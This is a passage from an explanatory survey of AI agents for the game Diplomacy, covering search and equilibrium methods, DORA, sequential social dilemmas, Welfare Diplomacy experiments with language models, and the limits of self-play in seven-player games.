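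The fight over Burgundy can serve as an example. France orders Paris to Burgundy and is deciding whether Marseilles should support the move or go to Spain. Suppose Burgundy is worth 2 points to France, Spain is worth 1, and losing Marseilles costs 3. The program draws three sets of orders for Germany and Italy:

| Sampled orders | Marseilles supports | Marseilles moves to Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Munich and Piedmont hold | 2 | 3 |
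| Munich to Burgundy, Piedmont holds | 2 | 1 |
| Munich to Burgundy, Piedmont to Marseilles | 0 | −2 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **0.67** |

The program chooses the support. It tests both candidates against the same three sets of orders, which makes the comparison fairer. If the move to Spain had happened to face only the first two sets, it would have averaged 2 and looked better.

Sampled Best Response improves only the current turn, and it can select only from actions sampled from the candidate policy. Anthony and colleagues therefore applied it repeatedly. They started from an imitation policy, used Sampled Best Response to play games, and trained a network to predict the actions this method selected. The new network supplied the policies for the next round, but half of the candidates still came from the original imitation policy.

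One copy of their strongest agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of the new agent. The version of DipNet that Paquette and colleagues had trained further through self-play scored only 15.1% against six copies of the original, barely more than an equally strong agent would score.

For their equilibrium search, Gray and colleagues take each power's most probable actions from the imitation policy, usually five times as many as the power has units, so a power with ten units has 50 candidates. If all seven powers had 50, there would be 50^7, or about 780 billion, joint actions. In each round, their version of regret matching tests each power's candidates only against the actions drawn for the other six powers, which takes 7 × 50 = 350 evaluations.

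A very short list can be enough. The imitation policy alone scored 20.2% against six DipNets, and adding search over just two candidates improved this by a wide margin. This suggests that a policy trained on human games ranks many good actions near the top, and that much of the benefit comes from choosing carefully among a few of them.

Considering more candidate actions helps little if the agent misjudges them. Ni and colleagues tested an agent that chose among up to ten candidates in games against six DipNets. A language model predicted the position after each candidate. The agent won more centres as the number of candidates rose when the model received both the agent's and the opponents' orders, but gained almost nothing from extra candidates when the model received only the agent's own. The model's predicted gains still rose in that case, because a longer list gives the agent more chances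 to pick an action that the model overrates.

### Finding actions that the network overlooks

A policy trained on human games mostly suggests actions that humans would play. DORA, an agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained without any human games, had to discover good actions for itself. It samples many actions for each player from a *proposal network* and keeps the most probable ones as candidates. It then finds an equilibrium among these candidates and trains the network to propose them with their equilibrium probabilities, so actions that turn out well become more likely to be proposed again.

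The network can learn an action only after sampling it. If it gives almost no probability to Austria's two good actions against Tyrolia, it will probably never sample them and so never learn them.

*Double-oracle search* is a way of adding missing actions. It starts with a few candidates for each player and finds an equilibrium among them. For each player, it then looks for the best response to this equilibrium among all possible actions. If that action does better than the current equilibrium, the program adds it to the candidates and solves the game again. It stops when no player can improve. (An *oracle* here is a routine that returns a best response, and a two-player game has two of them.)

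Diplomacy has too many actions to search for the best response among all of them, so DORA searches a limited pool. A pool of random actions would rarely contain anything useful. DORA instead makes small changes to actions that already work well:

1. Pick one of the player's most probable actions in the current equilibrium.
2. Pick a random place on the map and find the player's units next to it.
3. Give those units random new legal orders and leave the player's other orders as they were.
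4. Repeat until the pool is full, then take the action in it that scores best against the equilibrium.

This works because units can support moves only into provinces they could move to themselves, so units that need to coordinate are usually close together. Suppose a player has ten units, three of them near Tyrolia. At 26 orders per unit, the player has about 140 trillion complete actions, but only 26³ = 17,576 ways of ordering those three units.

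Bakhtin and colleagues compared these methods in the two-player game using Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. An agent trained without double-oracle search reached 927, one trained with a random pool reached 956, and one trained with local changes reached 1,023. The third agent's 96-point lead over the first corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. The researchers also added the search during play to three models they had already trained. A random pool helped only the weakest model, while local changes helped all three.

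DORA's superhuman play against a single opponent shows that a program can master the action space on its own. Even so, an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, or 85.8% when DORA used double-oracle search during play as well. Missing actions explain only part of this weakness. DORA also has to choose the right probabilities for its mixed strategy, while an opponent trained only to exploit a fixed agent doesn't need to balance its own.

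## Whether Diplomacy is a sequential social dilemma

Even an agent that finds excellent orders for its own units needs help from other players, who are all its rivals. Paquette and colleagues therefore describe Diplomacy as a *sequential social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, each player is tempted to act selfishly, but they all do worse if everyone does so. The dilemma is sequential if they face it over many turns.

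Two Diplomacy players can gain by cooperating at the expense of the other five, and either could betray their shared interest. The two can therefore face a social dilemma even though the game is zero-sum and all seven players can't gain by cooperating.

### Why players need allies

Calhamer points out that once players have taken the neutral centres, a power has on average about five centres and five units. If one average power attacks another, five units face five of equal strength, but if a third power joins the attack, ten face five. The two attackers also free the units that would otherwise guard their shared border. Anthony and colleagues write that because players need this help, relations between pairs of players are very different from a zero-sum contest, even when nobody can send messages.

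An experiment with another game suggests how much a player loses by having no allies. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game of conquest in which the first player to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Unlike Diplomacy, it has dice and hides most of the board. Agents based on six language models won 22.2% of their games. When the researchers barred an agent from negotiating but let its three opponents make deals with each other, it won 12.3%. An agent told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7%.

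Getting help was more valuable than giving it. Agents told to ask their opponents for more support won 30.9% of the time. Human players won 41.5% of their games against three AI opponents, and they promised support 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the language models. So alliances are useful even when only one player can win, but each ally has a reason to contribute as little as possible.

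### Combining against the leader

A successful alliance often puts one player in the lead, and if that player wins alone, called a solo, the other six get nothing. Paquette and colleagues note that the others commonly then work together to stop the leader and force a draw. *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, an article by a player, argues that if all seven players want the best possible result and nobody misses a deadline, three or four of them should share a draw. Yet about 40% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in a solo.

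Stopping a leader is a social dilemma of its own. Every other player wants somebody to do it, but units that hold the line can't capture centres elsewhere, and a neighbour may attack them from behind. *Balance of Power*, another article for players, warns that almost every game has two or three people set on winning who won't help keep the powers in balance.

Players also disagree about what to aim for when they can't win. In *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer describes a long argument between two schools. "Win Only" players think the next best result is a draw, while "Strong Second" players think a good performance in a lost game should also count. A player who values second place has less reason to stop a leader and may even help one.

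Paquette and colleagues also counted how often each power survived when another power won:

| Winner | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | – | 79% | 62% | 55% | 40% | 29% | 15% |
| England | 47% | – | 30% | 16% | 49% | 33% | 80% |
| France | 40% | 26% | – | 22% | 45% | 59% | 77% |
| Germany | 44% | 26% | 39% | – | 61% | 27% | 80% |
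| Italy | 15% | 65% | 56% | 61% | – | 56% | 25% |
| Russia | 25% | 52% | 77% | 38% | 63% | – | 42% |
| Turkey | 9% | 78% | 71% | 56% | 23% | 31% | – |

Most of the powers eliminated are close to the winner. When Turkey wins, Austria survives in 9% of games and England, on the other side of the map, survives in 78%. When England wins, Germany survives in 16% of games and Turkey in 80%. A winner needs 18 centres and usually takes the closest ones, so a high survival rate doesn't prove that two powers were allies. Turkey survives in 42% of Russian wins, for example, while Austria survives in 25%. That could be because Russia and Turkey often attack Austria together, but we can't confirm this from the table.

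Adding up each row shows that the winner had between 2.6 and 3.0 surviving opponents on average, all of whom scored 0. They could have shared a draw if they had stopped the winner.

### What a stab is worth

The scoring rule affects which allies are worth attacking. Take two examples in which each attacker gains two centres and the game then ends in a draw. In one, the leader of three survivors takes two centres from its stronger ally, which changes the counts from 14, 12 and 8 to 16, 10 and 8. In the other, two large powers eliminate a small ally, which changes the counts from 15, 15 and 4 to 17 and 17. Each attacker's score rises by this many percentage points:

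| Stab | Equal shares | In proportion to centres | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader weakens an ally | 0 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Two powers eliminate a small ally | 16.7 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Splitting the score equally among survivors rewards players for eliminating small allies, while sum-of-squares scoring rewards them for attacking large ones. Agents trained under different scoring rules may therefore learn to betray different partners.

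A stab can also lead to a solo, which is worth 1 under all three rules. Suppose a player can either accept an *n*-way draw or make an all-out attack that ends in a win or in defeat. With equal shares the draw is worth 1/*n*, so attacking has the higher expected score if its chance of success is above 1/*n*. That threshold is one in two for a two-way draw and one in four for a four-way draw, so a draw shared among more players gives each of them more reason to attack.

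Players call the removal of small allies "draw whittling". It can backfire, because the remaining small powers can see that they may be next. *Whittling the Draw Size* advises offering the victim a chance of revenge. If the victim has lost interest in the game, the article suggests pointing out to the next power in line what just happened.

### The formal definition

The term "sequential social dilemma" comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They start from a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are:

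| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | *R* (reward) | *S* (sucker) |
| **Player defects** | *T* (temptation) | *P* (punishment) |

The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

1. *R* > *P*: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*: mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
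4. *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*: a player has some reason to defect.

If *T* > *R*, the reason to defect is *greed*, because a player gains by exploiting someone who cooperates. If *P* > *S*, the reason is *fear*, because cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

In most real situations, people can't cooperate or defect with a single move. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above a higher threshold as defecting. Policies in between get neither label. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the average long-run payoff of a player who follows policy *x* while the other follows *y*, and let C and D be a cooperative and a defecting policy. Then

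*R* = *V*(C, C), *S* = *V*(C, D), *T* = *V*(D, C), *P* = *V*(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the four conditions from at least one state of the game.

They tested this on Gathering, a simple video game in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. A hit earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the opponent for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched peaceful policies from the rich environments and aggressive ones from the poor environments against each other, and the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

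### A border between two neighbours

The same test can be applied to two neighbours in Diplomacy. Suppose France and Germany agree to leave Burgundy empty. If both keep the agreement, they can send their armies elsewhere, and each captures two centres from other players over the next year or two. If only one of them attacks across the border, it gains three centres and its neighbour loses two. If both attack, they block each other and nobody gains anything. The numbers are invented, but they fit the rules:

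| | France | Germany | The other five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave the border open | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| Only France attacks | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Only Germany attacks | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *R* = 2, *T* = 3, *S* = −2 and *P* = 0. All the conditions hold:

1. *R* > *P*, since 2 > 0.
2. *R* > *S*, since 2 > −2.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*, since 4 > 1.
4. *T* > *R*, since 3 > 2, and *P* > *S*, since 0 > −2.

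Both greed and fear are present, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Germany does, France gains more centres by attacking, and the same is true for Germany. If both attack, each gains 0 centres when they could have gained 2.

Every row sums to zero, but the other five players' losses vary from row to row, so France and Germany have more to share in some rows than in others. This creates the dilemma, and the other five players would like France and Germany to fight.

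The two-player version of Diplomacy can't contain this kind of dilemma. If France and Germany were the only players, their payoffs would add up to a fixed total *c*, and with equal positions each would get *c*/2 whether they both cooperated or both fought. *R* would then equal *P*, and the first condition would fail.

The payoffs can also change during a game. If Turkey has 16 centres and a war between France and Germany would let it win, France's three extra centres may be worth less than continued peace. *T* then falls below *R*, so greed disappears. France may still fear that Germany hasn't noticed the danger and will attack.

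### Was Diplomacy the first benchmark of its kind?

Paquette and colleagues claim that Diplomacy is the first non-cooperative benchmark to offer "complex sequential social dilemmas in a rich environment". Game theorists call a game non-cooperative if the players can't make binding agreements, even though they can still cooperate.

Gathering was already a non-cooperative sequential social dilemma two years earlier, so the claim depends on the words "complex" and "rich". Paquette and colleagues have a good case there. Gathering has two agents, each with eight possible actions, while a turn in Diplomacy usually has more than 10^40 joint actions. Their paper also claims, more cautiously, that Diplomacy is "one of the first" such games with a rich environment. It doesn't calculate *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* for Diplomacy. It argues that the game is a social dilemma by pointing to the questions players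 face each turn, such as whether to help someone and whether they will need that person later.

A more serious objection is that the seven players have no collective interest to betray. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that every outcome of standard Diplomacy is Pareto-efficient, because the scores have a fixed total. The seven players average one seventh of that total whether they all cooperate or all fight.

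This matters because researchers now check whether their environments are social dilemmas. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of sequential social dilemmas for training agents, uses *Schelling diagrams*, which plot the payoffs for cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In a dilemma for the whole group, everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect. Standard Diplomacy would fail this test with all seven players and could pass it only for a smaller group. The 2019 claim is therefore right about pairs and alliances but wrong if it means all seven players.

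### Alliance dilemmas

This situation fits the definition of an *alliance dilemma* that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) give in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. A zero-sum game with more than two players contains an alliance dilemma if two of the players face a social dilemma when the policies of all the others are held fixed. They do not require the third condition, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, but call the dilemma strict if it also holds.

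To find out how common these dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games in which each player had two actions. All three players had the same options and payoffs, and the payoffs added up to 1. One player was "stubborn" and chose between the actions with fixed probabilities. For each game, they tried 11 sets of probabilities and checked whether any of them created a social dilemma for the other two players. This happened in 54% of the games, and in 12% of those the dilemma was strict. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

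These percentages show that alliance dilemmas can arise even when the players' total payoff is fixed. They don't measure how often such dilemmas arise in Diplomacy, because its payoffs are far from random.

In the game *Matching*, a player who chooses differently from the other two loses, and the others get half each. In *Odd One Out*, a player who chooses differently wins everything. In both, all three share equally if they choose the same action. Suppose the stubborn player always chooses action 0. In Matching, the other two cooperate by both choosing 1, which makes the stubborn player lose. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by both choosing 0, which stops the stubborn player from winning.

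| | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border example | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Matching | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | Fear |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Greed |

Hughes and colleagues had two agents learn these games by gradually shifting towards actions that brought higher rewards. In Matching, the agents ended up copying the stubborn player and getting 1/3 each, unless they started at the best solution, which gives them 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, both tended towards choosing 1, so the stubborn player won every time and they got nothing. Each could have averaged 3/8 if each had chosen 0 three quarters of the time.

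### Gifts and contracts

The researchers then tried a longer game called *Gifting*. Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. After 15 turns, whoever has the most chips wins, and tied players share the prize. Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so if everyone else throws their chips away, a player does best to do the same. The result is a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. But two players who exchange chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each. Each would do even better by accepting the other's gifts and giving nothing back.

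Three agents that learned independently soon stopped giving, and their games ended in a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied the actions of another, the copied agent learned to give, and the two shared the win. It could learn to cooperate with a partner that already returned favours, but the independent learners never learned to return favours themselves.

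Hughes and colleagues next allowed the agents to sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game forced them to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shared the win against a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips.

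In a more realistic version, contracts weren't binding. An agent that signed one had six turns to do what it had promised and received a penalty of 1 if it failed. This made learning harder, because agents act almost at random early in training, so they break most of their contracts, get punished and learn never to sign another. The researchers solved this by making agents offer randomly chosen contracts with a probability of at least one half during training. The agents first signed agreements to throw their chips away, then discovered agreements to exchange them, and finally formed two-player alliances. They still gave less than they did under binding contracts, probably because some partners broke their promises.

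Diplomacy's rules don't enforce agreements, so its players can't use this solution. The experiments also use much smaller games than Diplomacy, and the definition covers only games with two actions per player. Hughes and colleagues leave the sequential version, in which players choose between whole policies, to future work. Still, the border example has the structure they describe, and their results suggest that an agent may not learn to form alliances even when they would benefit it.

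A study of language models also found that enforcement works well. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models played once with no further rules, they all defected throughout. The researchers then compared four ways of encouraging cooperation:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again and remember what happened.
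- *Reputation*: players change partners but can see how each new partner behaved before.
- *Mediation*: players can let a third party choose for them, knowing in advance how it will decide.
- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition became much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners. Diplomacy players meet the same six opponents every turn and can see all their past orders, so they have repetition and some of the benefits of reputation, but they don't have contracts or mediation. In these dilemmas, though, all the players can gain together, so the results may not carry over to alliances formed against somebody else.

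### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues changed the game because its players have no collective interest. They argue that standard Diplomacy measures cooperation poorly because even temporary cooperation harms the players outside it, and because a skilled player probably spends much of the game deceiving others and undermining their plans. A high score could reflect those skills more than an ability to find shared goals.

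Their version, *Welfare Diplomacy*, has three new rules:

1. After each Winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to the number of centres they own minus the number of units they have.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner.

Players may keep fewer units than they have centres, and they earn one point a year for each centre beyond their number of units. A power with five centres and two units earns three points a year, while one with five centres and five units earns nothing. If the seven players divided all 34 centres among themselves and disbanded every unit, they would earn 34 points a year in total, compared with none if they all kept one unit per centre. The total is no longer fixed, so all seven can gain by disarming. But a player without units can't defend its centres, so the others are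 tempted to rearm and attack.

The researchers considered a simpler change, in which the game ends after a fixed number of turns and each player scores the square root of their number of centres. A player with five centres would then gain 0.41 by taking two more but lose 0.50 by losing two, so attacks would often not be worth the risk. They rejected this change because players could do well by taking the neutral centres and then standing still. In Welfare Diplomacy, players also have to agree on when and how to disarm.

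Mukobi and colleagues prove that self-interested players can keep an agreement to disarm in a simplified game with at least six players. Everyone takes one neutral centre, disbands all their units in an agreed year, and helps punish anyone who breaks the agreement. This is a Nash equilibrium for any agreed year except two years before the end, when a cheat has time to rebuild and seize undefended centres but the others don't have time to retaliate. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points but relies more on the threat of punishment.

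Players can also disagree about how to share the gains. On another simplified map, two players want the same neutral centre, and each gets it in one of two equilibria. The researchers expect the same problem in the Balkans on the real map, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can all claim some of Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. If they can't agree, they may all have to keep their armies.

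### How language models played it

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in ten-year games. In each game, one model played all seven powers, with three rounds of messages per turn. They measured the result by *Nash welfare*, the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average points per year. This measure rewards an even distribution and is zero if any player gets nothing. The best possible result is about 4.84, which requires that six powers hold five centres each, Italy holds four, and no power has any units after the first year.

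GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 did better than a program that chose actions at random, but many models did not. More rounds of messages generally led to higher welfare, and removing all messages reduced it considerably.

GPT-4 also captured far fewer centres from other players in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. This shows that the new rules discourage fighting, as their designers intended, but not that GPT-4 had found a stable agreement. The seven copies of GPT-4 might have disarmed even if nobody could have punished a player for cheating.

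To test this, the researchers built an *exploiter* that pretends to cooperate:

1. It plays like the GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or until three years have passed.
2. It then switches to a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for standard no-press Diplomacy, and attacks.
3. When an exploiter has more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it switches back, disbands its units and collects points.

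A single exploiter could take advantage of the other six players. With two, the measured gain was smaller because they had to share what they conquered and the measure counted only the less successful of the two.

In one game, Germany captured one of England's home centres. England, which had no units left, still described Germany as upholding its non-aggression pacts. France, which had a single unit, responded to the attack by telling Germany how glad it was that their peaceful coexistence continued. Austria noticed that Germany was aggressive but disbanded its last unit anyway to earn another point.

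The high welfare therefore came mostly from unearned trust. In the equilibrium that Mukobi and colleagues describe, players disarm because the others will punish an attack. GPT-4 agents disarmed but then failed to organise any punishment. Testing only games among identical agents would not have revealed this.

The evidence is limited to five games per condition and to models from 2023. Welfare Diplomacy also has no community of experienced human players to learn from or compare with. It measures something different from the original game, since nobody has to decide whether to leave an alliance to try for a solo win.

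### Later uses of Welfare Diplomacy

Some later researchers have used the new rules without always making that clear. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, includes Diplomacy, but its prompt for Germany gives the rules of Welfare Diplomacy, with Welfare Points and a fixed end in 1910. A model that does well under these rules hasn't necessarily learned to win the standard game.

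*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy to study how translation errors affect cooperation. Seven copies of Google's Gemma language model played four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase. They reached higher Nash welfare when they could talk than when they couldn't. Random messages didn't have the same benefit, so the content mattered.

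In other games, four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model translated messages between the groups. Average welfare changed little, but the number of conflicts and failed orders varied more. In 46 cases, the model translated "disarmament" as its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts, with a correlation of 0.34 across 75 games. The researchers' standard measure of translation quality hardly reflected these errors.

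## Why self-play is not enough with seven players

Programs became superhuman at chess, Go and two-player poker through self-play, and DORA did the same in the two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, an agent trained this way can easily beat a single outsider playing against six copies of it, yet do poorly among human-like opponents. Self-play is reliable in two-player zero-sum games because of properties that disappear when even one more player is added.

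### What an equilibrium guarantees two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum average score whatever the opponent does. In the standoff over Naples and Tunis, if Italy guards Naples two times in three, it loses 2/3 of a point on average whether Turkey attacks Naples, attacks Tunis or switches between them. If neither side starts with an advantage, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average.

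Players can also combine strategies from different equilibria. Suppose two programs train separately and learn different equilibria. The first player's strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game, *v*, against any opponent, and the second player's strategy guarantees that the first gets no more than *v*. When they meet, the first player therefore gets exactly *v*, as it would in either equilibrium. Anthony and colleagues call such solutions "interchangeable". Self-play only has to find one equilibrium, and it doesn't matter which.

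### Why both guarantees fail with three players

The three-player game Matching shows why self-play is not enough. Each player chooses 0 or 1, players who agree share the prize, and anyone who differs gets nothing. All three choosing 0 and all three choosing 1 are both Nash equilibria, because anyone who switches alone drops from 1/3 of the prize to nothing.

If a player from a group that always chooses 0 joins two players from a group that always chooses 1, the newcomer gets nothing. All three are following an equilibrium strategy, but the strategies are no longer interchangeable.

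Matching also has no strategy that protects a player against losing. The most a player can guarantee on average is 1/6, half of a fair share, by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the other two both choose 1, this player matches them half the time and gets 1/3, and otherwise gets nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players who switch together can still gain at the third player's expense.

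Bakhtin and colleagues describe the same problem in Diplomacy in their 2021 paper on DORA. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both want to drive a German army out of Munich. France can attack with Italy's support, or Italy can attack with France's. If both attack, all three units are equally strong and the German army stays. If both order a support, nobody attacks. In a no-press game, France and Italy can't discuss beforehand who will attack. Either arrangement could become a habit among players who meet often, and a player used to one would fail in a group used to the other.

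In a seven-player version of Matching, the players in the majority share the prize equally and the others get nothing. This game shows what incompatible habits would look like in a one-versus-six test. A player who always chooses 0 scores nothing against six who always choose 1, as does a player who always chooses 1 against six who always choose 0. Both agents do badly alone, whereas if one were simply stronger, it should do well alone and its rival should do badly.

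### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Programs can solve two-player zero-sum games in *polynomial time*, which means the work grows at a manageable rate as the payoff table gets larger. Finding a Nash equilibrium in general is *PPAD-complete*, as Anthony and colleagues note. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

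The fixed total of the scores in Diplomacy doesn't make the game easier to solve. Any two-player game can become a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose score is the negative of the other two players' combined score. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player games with any payoffs.

These results concern the worst case, and programs can often find a good approximation. Regret matching, the method that Gray and colleagues use for single turns, generally guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and tells each player their part, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and always play one fixed action. Real players have no such referee. But when Gray and colleagues measured how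 much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, they found that the average policies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn game.

Even a perfect method for finding equilibria would not settle which one to play, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*. The best choice depends on what the other players are used to.

### DipNet plays itself

Paquette and colleagues were the first to try self-play with a deep network in the full seven-player game. They started from their imitation model, DipNet, and trained it for about a million steps with *advantage actor-critic*, a standard method that raises or lowers an action's probability depending on whether it turns out better or worse than a value network predicted.

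They then ran a tournament of 1,378 games, drawing a program at random for each power, and computed TrueSkill ratings, which work much like Elo ratings. The imitation model scored 28.1 and the self-play model 27.4, not a significant difference. Albert, the best of the older programs, scored 24.5.

In the one-versus-six games, one self-play agent won 14.0% of its games outright against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent won only 6.2% against six self-play agents. Self-play training had made a group of these agents harder for a lone imitation agent to beat, but it had not made them better in a mixed group.

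Self-play also made the agents worse at helping each other. Paquette and colleagues counted supports given to another power's unit, and called a support effective if the move or defence would have failed without it. These foreign supports rose from 7.4% of all supports to 9.1% after self-play, but the share of them that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Multiplying these figures shows that effective foreign supports fell from about 0.75% of all supports to 0.48%. In human no-press games, the figure is about 1.1%.

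Anthony and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better network and without the reward for capturing centres along the way. Their agent's score against six imitation agents rose for about three million steps and then gradually declined. After self-play, pairs of powers close enough to attack each other were at peace less often, and whether they were at peace or in conflict on one turn was less predictive of the next.

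### Best responses to earlier versions

Ordinary self-play can go in circles if each new version of the agent is a best response to the last, as it would in the standoff over Naples and Tunis. *Fictitious play* avoids this by having each version respond to the average of all earlier ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. For more players, Anthony and colleagues prove only that an idealised form of the method approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

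"Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration" first compares these ideas in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several fields and the player with the most coins in a field wins it. With ten coins and three fields, a division of 4, 3 and 3 loses to 5, 4 and 1, and every other fixed division can be beaten too. Repeated exact best responses made no progress, because each new strategy was as easy to beat as the last. Fictitious play kept improving. The repeated version also worked much better when the exact best response was replaced with Sampled Best Response, which compares only a few randomly drawn actions, because the randomness kept it from always choosing the same action.

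For Diplomacy, they trained three kinds of agent, all starting from an imitation policy:

- *IBR* (iterated best response) responds to the latest version of itself.
- *FPPI-1* learns to imitate the average of all its best responses so far.
- *FPPI-2* learns only the newest best response, but works it out against opponents drawn from all earlier versions.

The table gives the score of one agent (row) against six copies of another (column), averaged over five training runs of each new method:

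| One agent | Six DipNets | Six self-play DipNets | Six FPPI-1 | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Self-play DipNet | 15.1% | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 28.0% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three methods clearly beat both versions of DipNet. In games among the three new agents, FPPI-2 did best and FPPI-1 did worst, but FPPI-1 did best against six DipNets. During training, the new agents soon stopped improving against DipNet, a model of human play, although they continued to improve against a mixture of 15 agents trained by similar methods.

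The researchers also varied the source of the candidate actions. In the main versions of IBR and FPPI-2, half came from the original imitation policy and half from the agent's latest policy. When all of them came from the latest policy, IBR's score against six DipNets fell from 20.7% to 14.3% and FPPI-2's fell from 19.4% to 13.2%, roughly level with their opponents. Their scores against agents of their own kind hardly changed. Candidates from the policy that imitated humans had apparently kept the agents familiar with human habits.

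Training made the agents stronger but left them exploitable by an opponent that knew their policy. Nearly every saved version beat the ones before it, so the agents weren't just cycling between strategies. But the strongest exploiters, which used Sampled Best Response against an agent's known policy, reached a 48% win rate when one of them played six copies of the agent, more than three times an equal share. These exploiters did about as well against late versions as against early ones. Exploiters that saw only a few samples of the agent's play and couldn't use its value network became less successful as training went on.

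### SearchBot stays close to human play

Gray and colleagues used no self-play training. Their equilibrium program, SearchBot, evaluates its candidate actions by simulating two or three more movement turns, with the imitation policy playing all seven powers, and then scoring the resulting positions with a value network trained on human games. Its evaluation of later turns is therefore based on how humans play.

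SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, winning 16, drawing 43 and losing 57. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which is almost twice an equal one-seventh share. The site's rating system, which accounts for the strength of opponents, ranked it 17th among 901 no-press players.

The researchers also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. Each game had one expert and six copies of a program, with 35 games per program. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, then 22.5% against the improved imitation policy, and finally 5.7% against SearchBot, when they had the most practice. An agent trained to exploit a faster network that imitated SearchBot scored at least 42%, but the real SearchBot is probably harder to exploit.

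SearchBot chooses its actions by looking for an equilibrium, so separate copies could settle on incompatible equilibria. Gray and colleagues tested this by averaging the policies from independent searches of the same positions. The average was about as close to an equilibrium as the individual policies. This may be because every search used the same imitation policy to choose candidate actions and predict later turns.

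### DORA with two players

DORA makes it possible to compare two and seven players using nearly the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues started it from random networks and rewarded it only for the result of the game. On each turn, it finds an equilibrium among its candidate actions and uses this to update the estimated value of the position:

*V*(*s*) ← (1 − α)*V*(*s*) + α(*r*(*s*) + γ Σ σ(*a*)*V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)))

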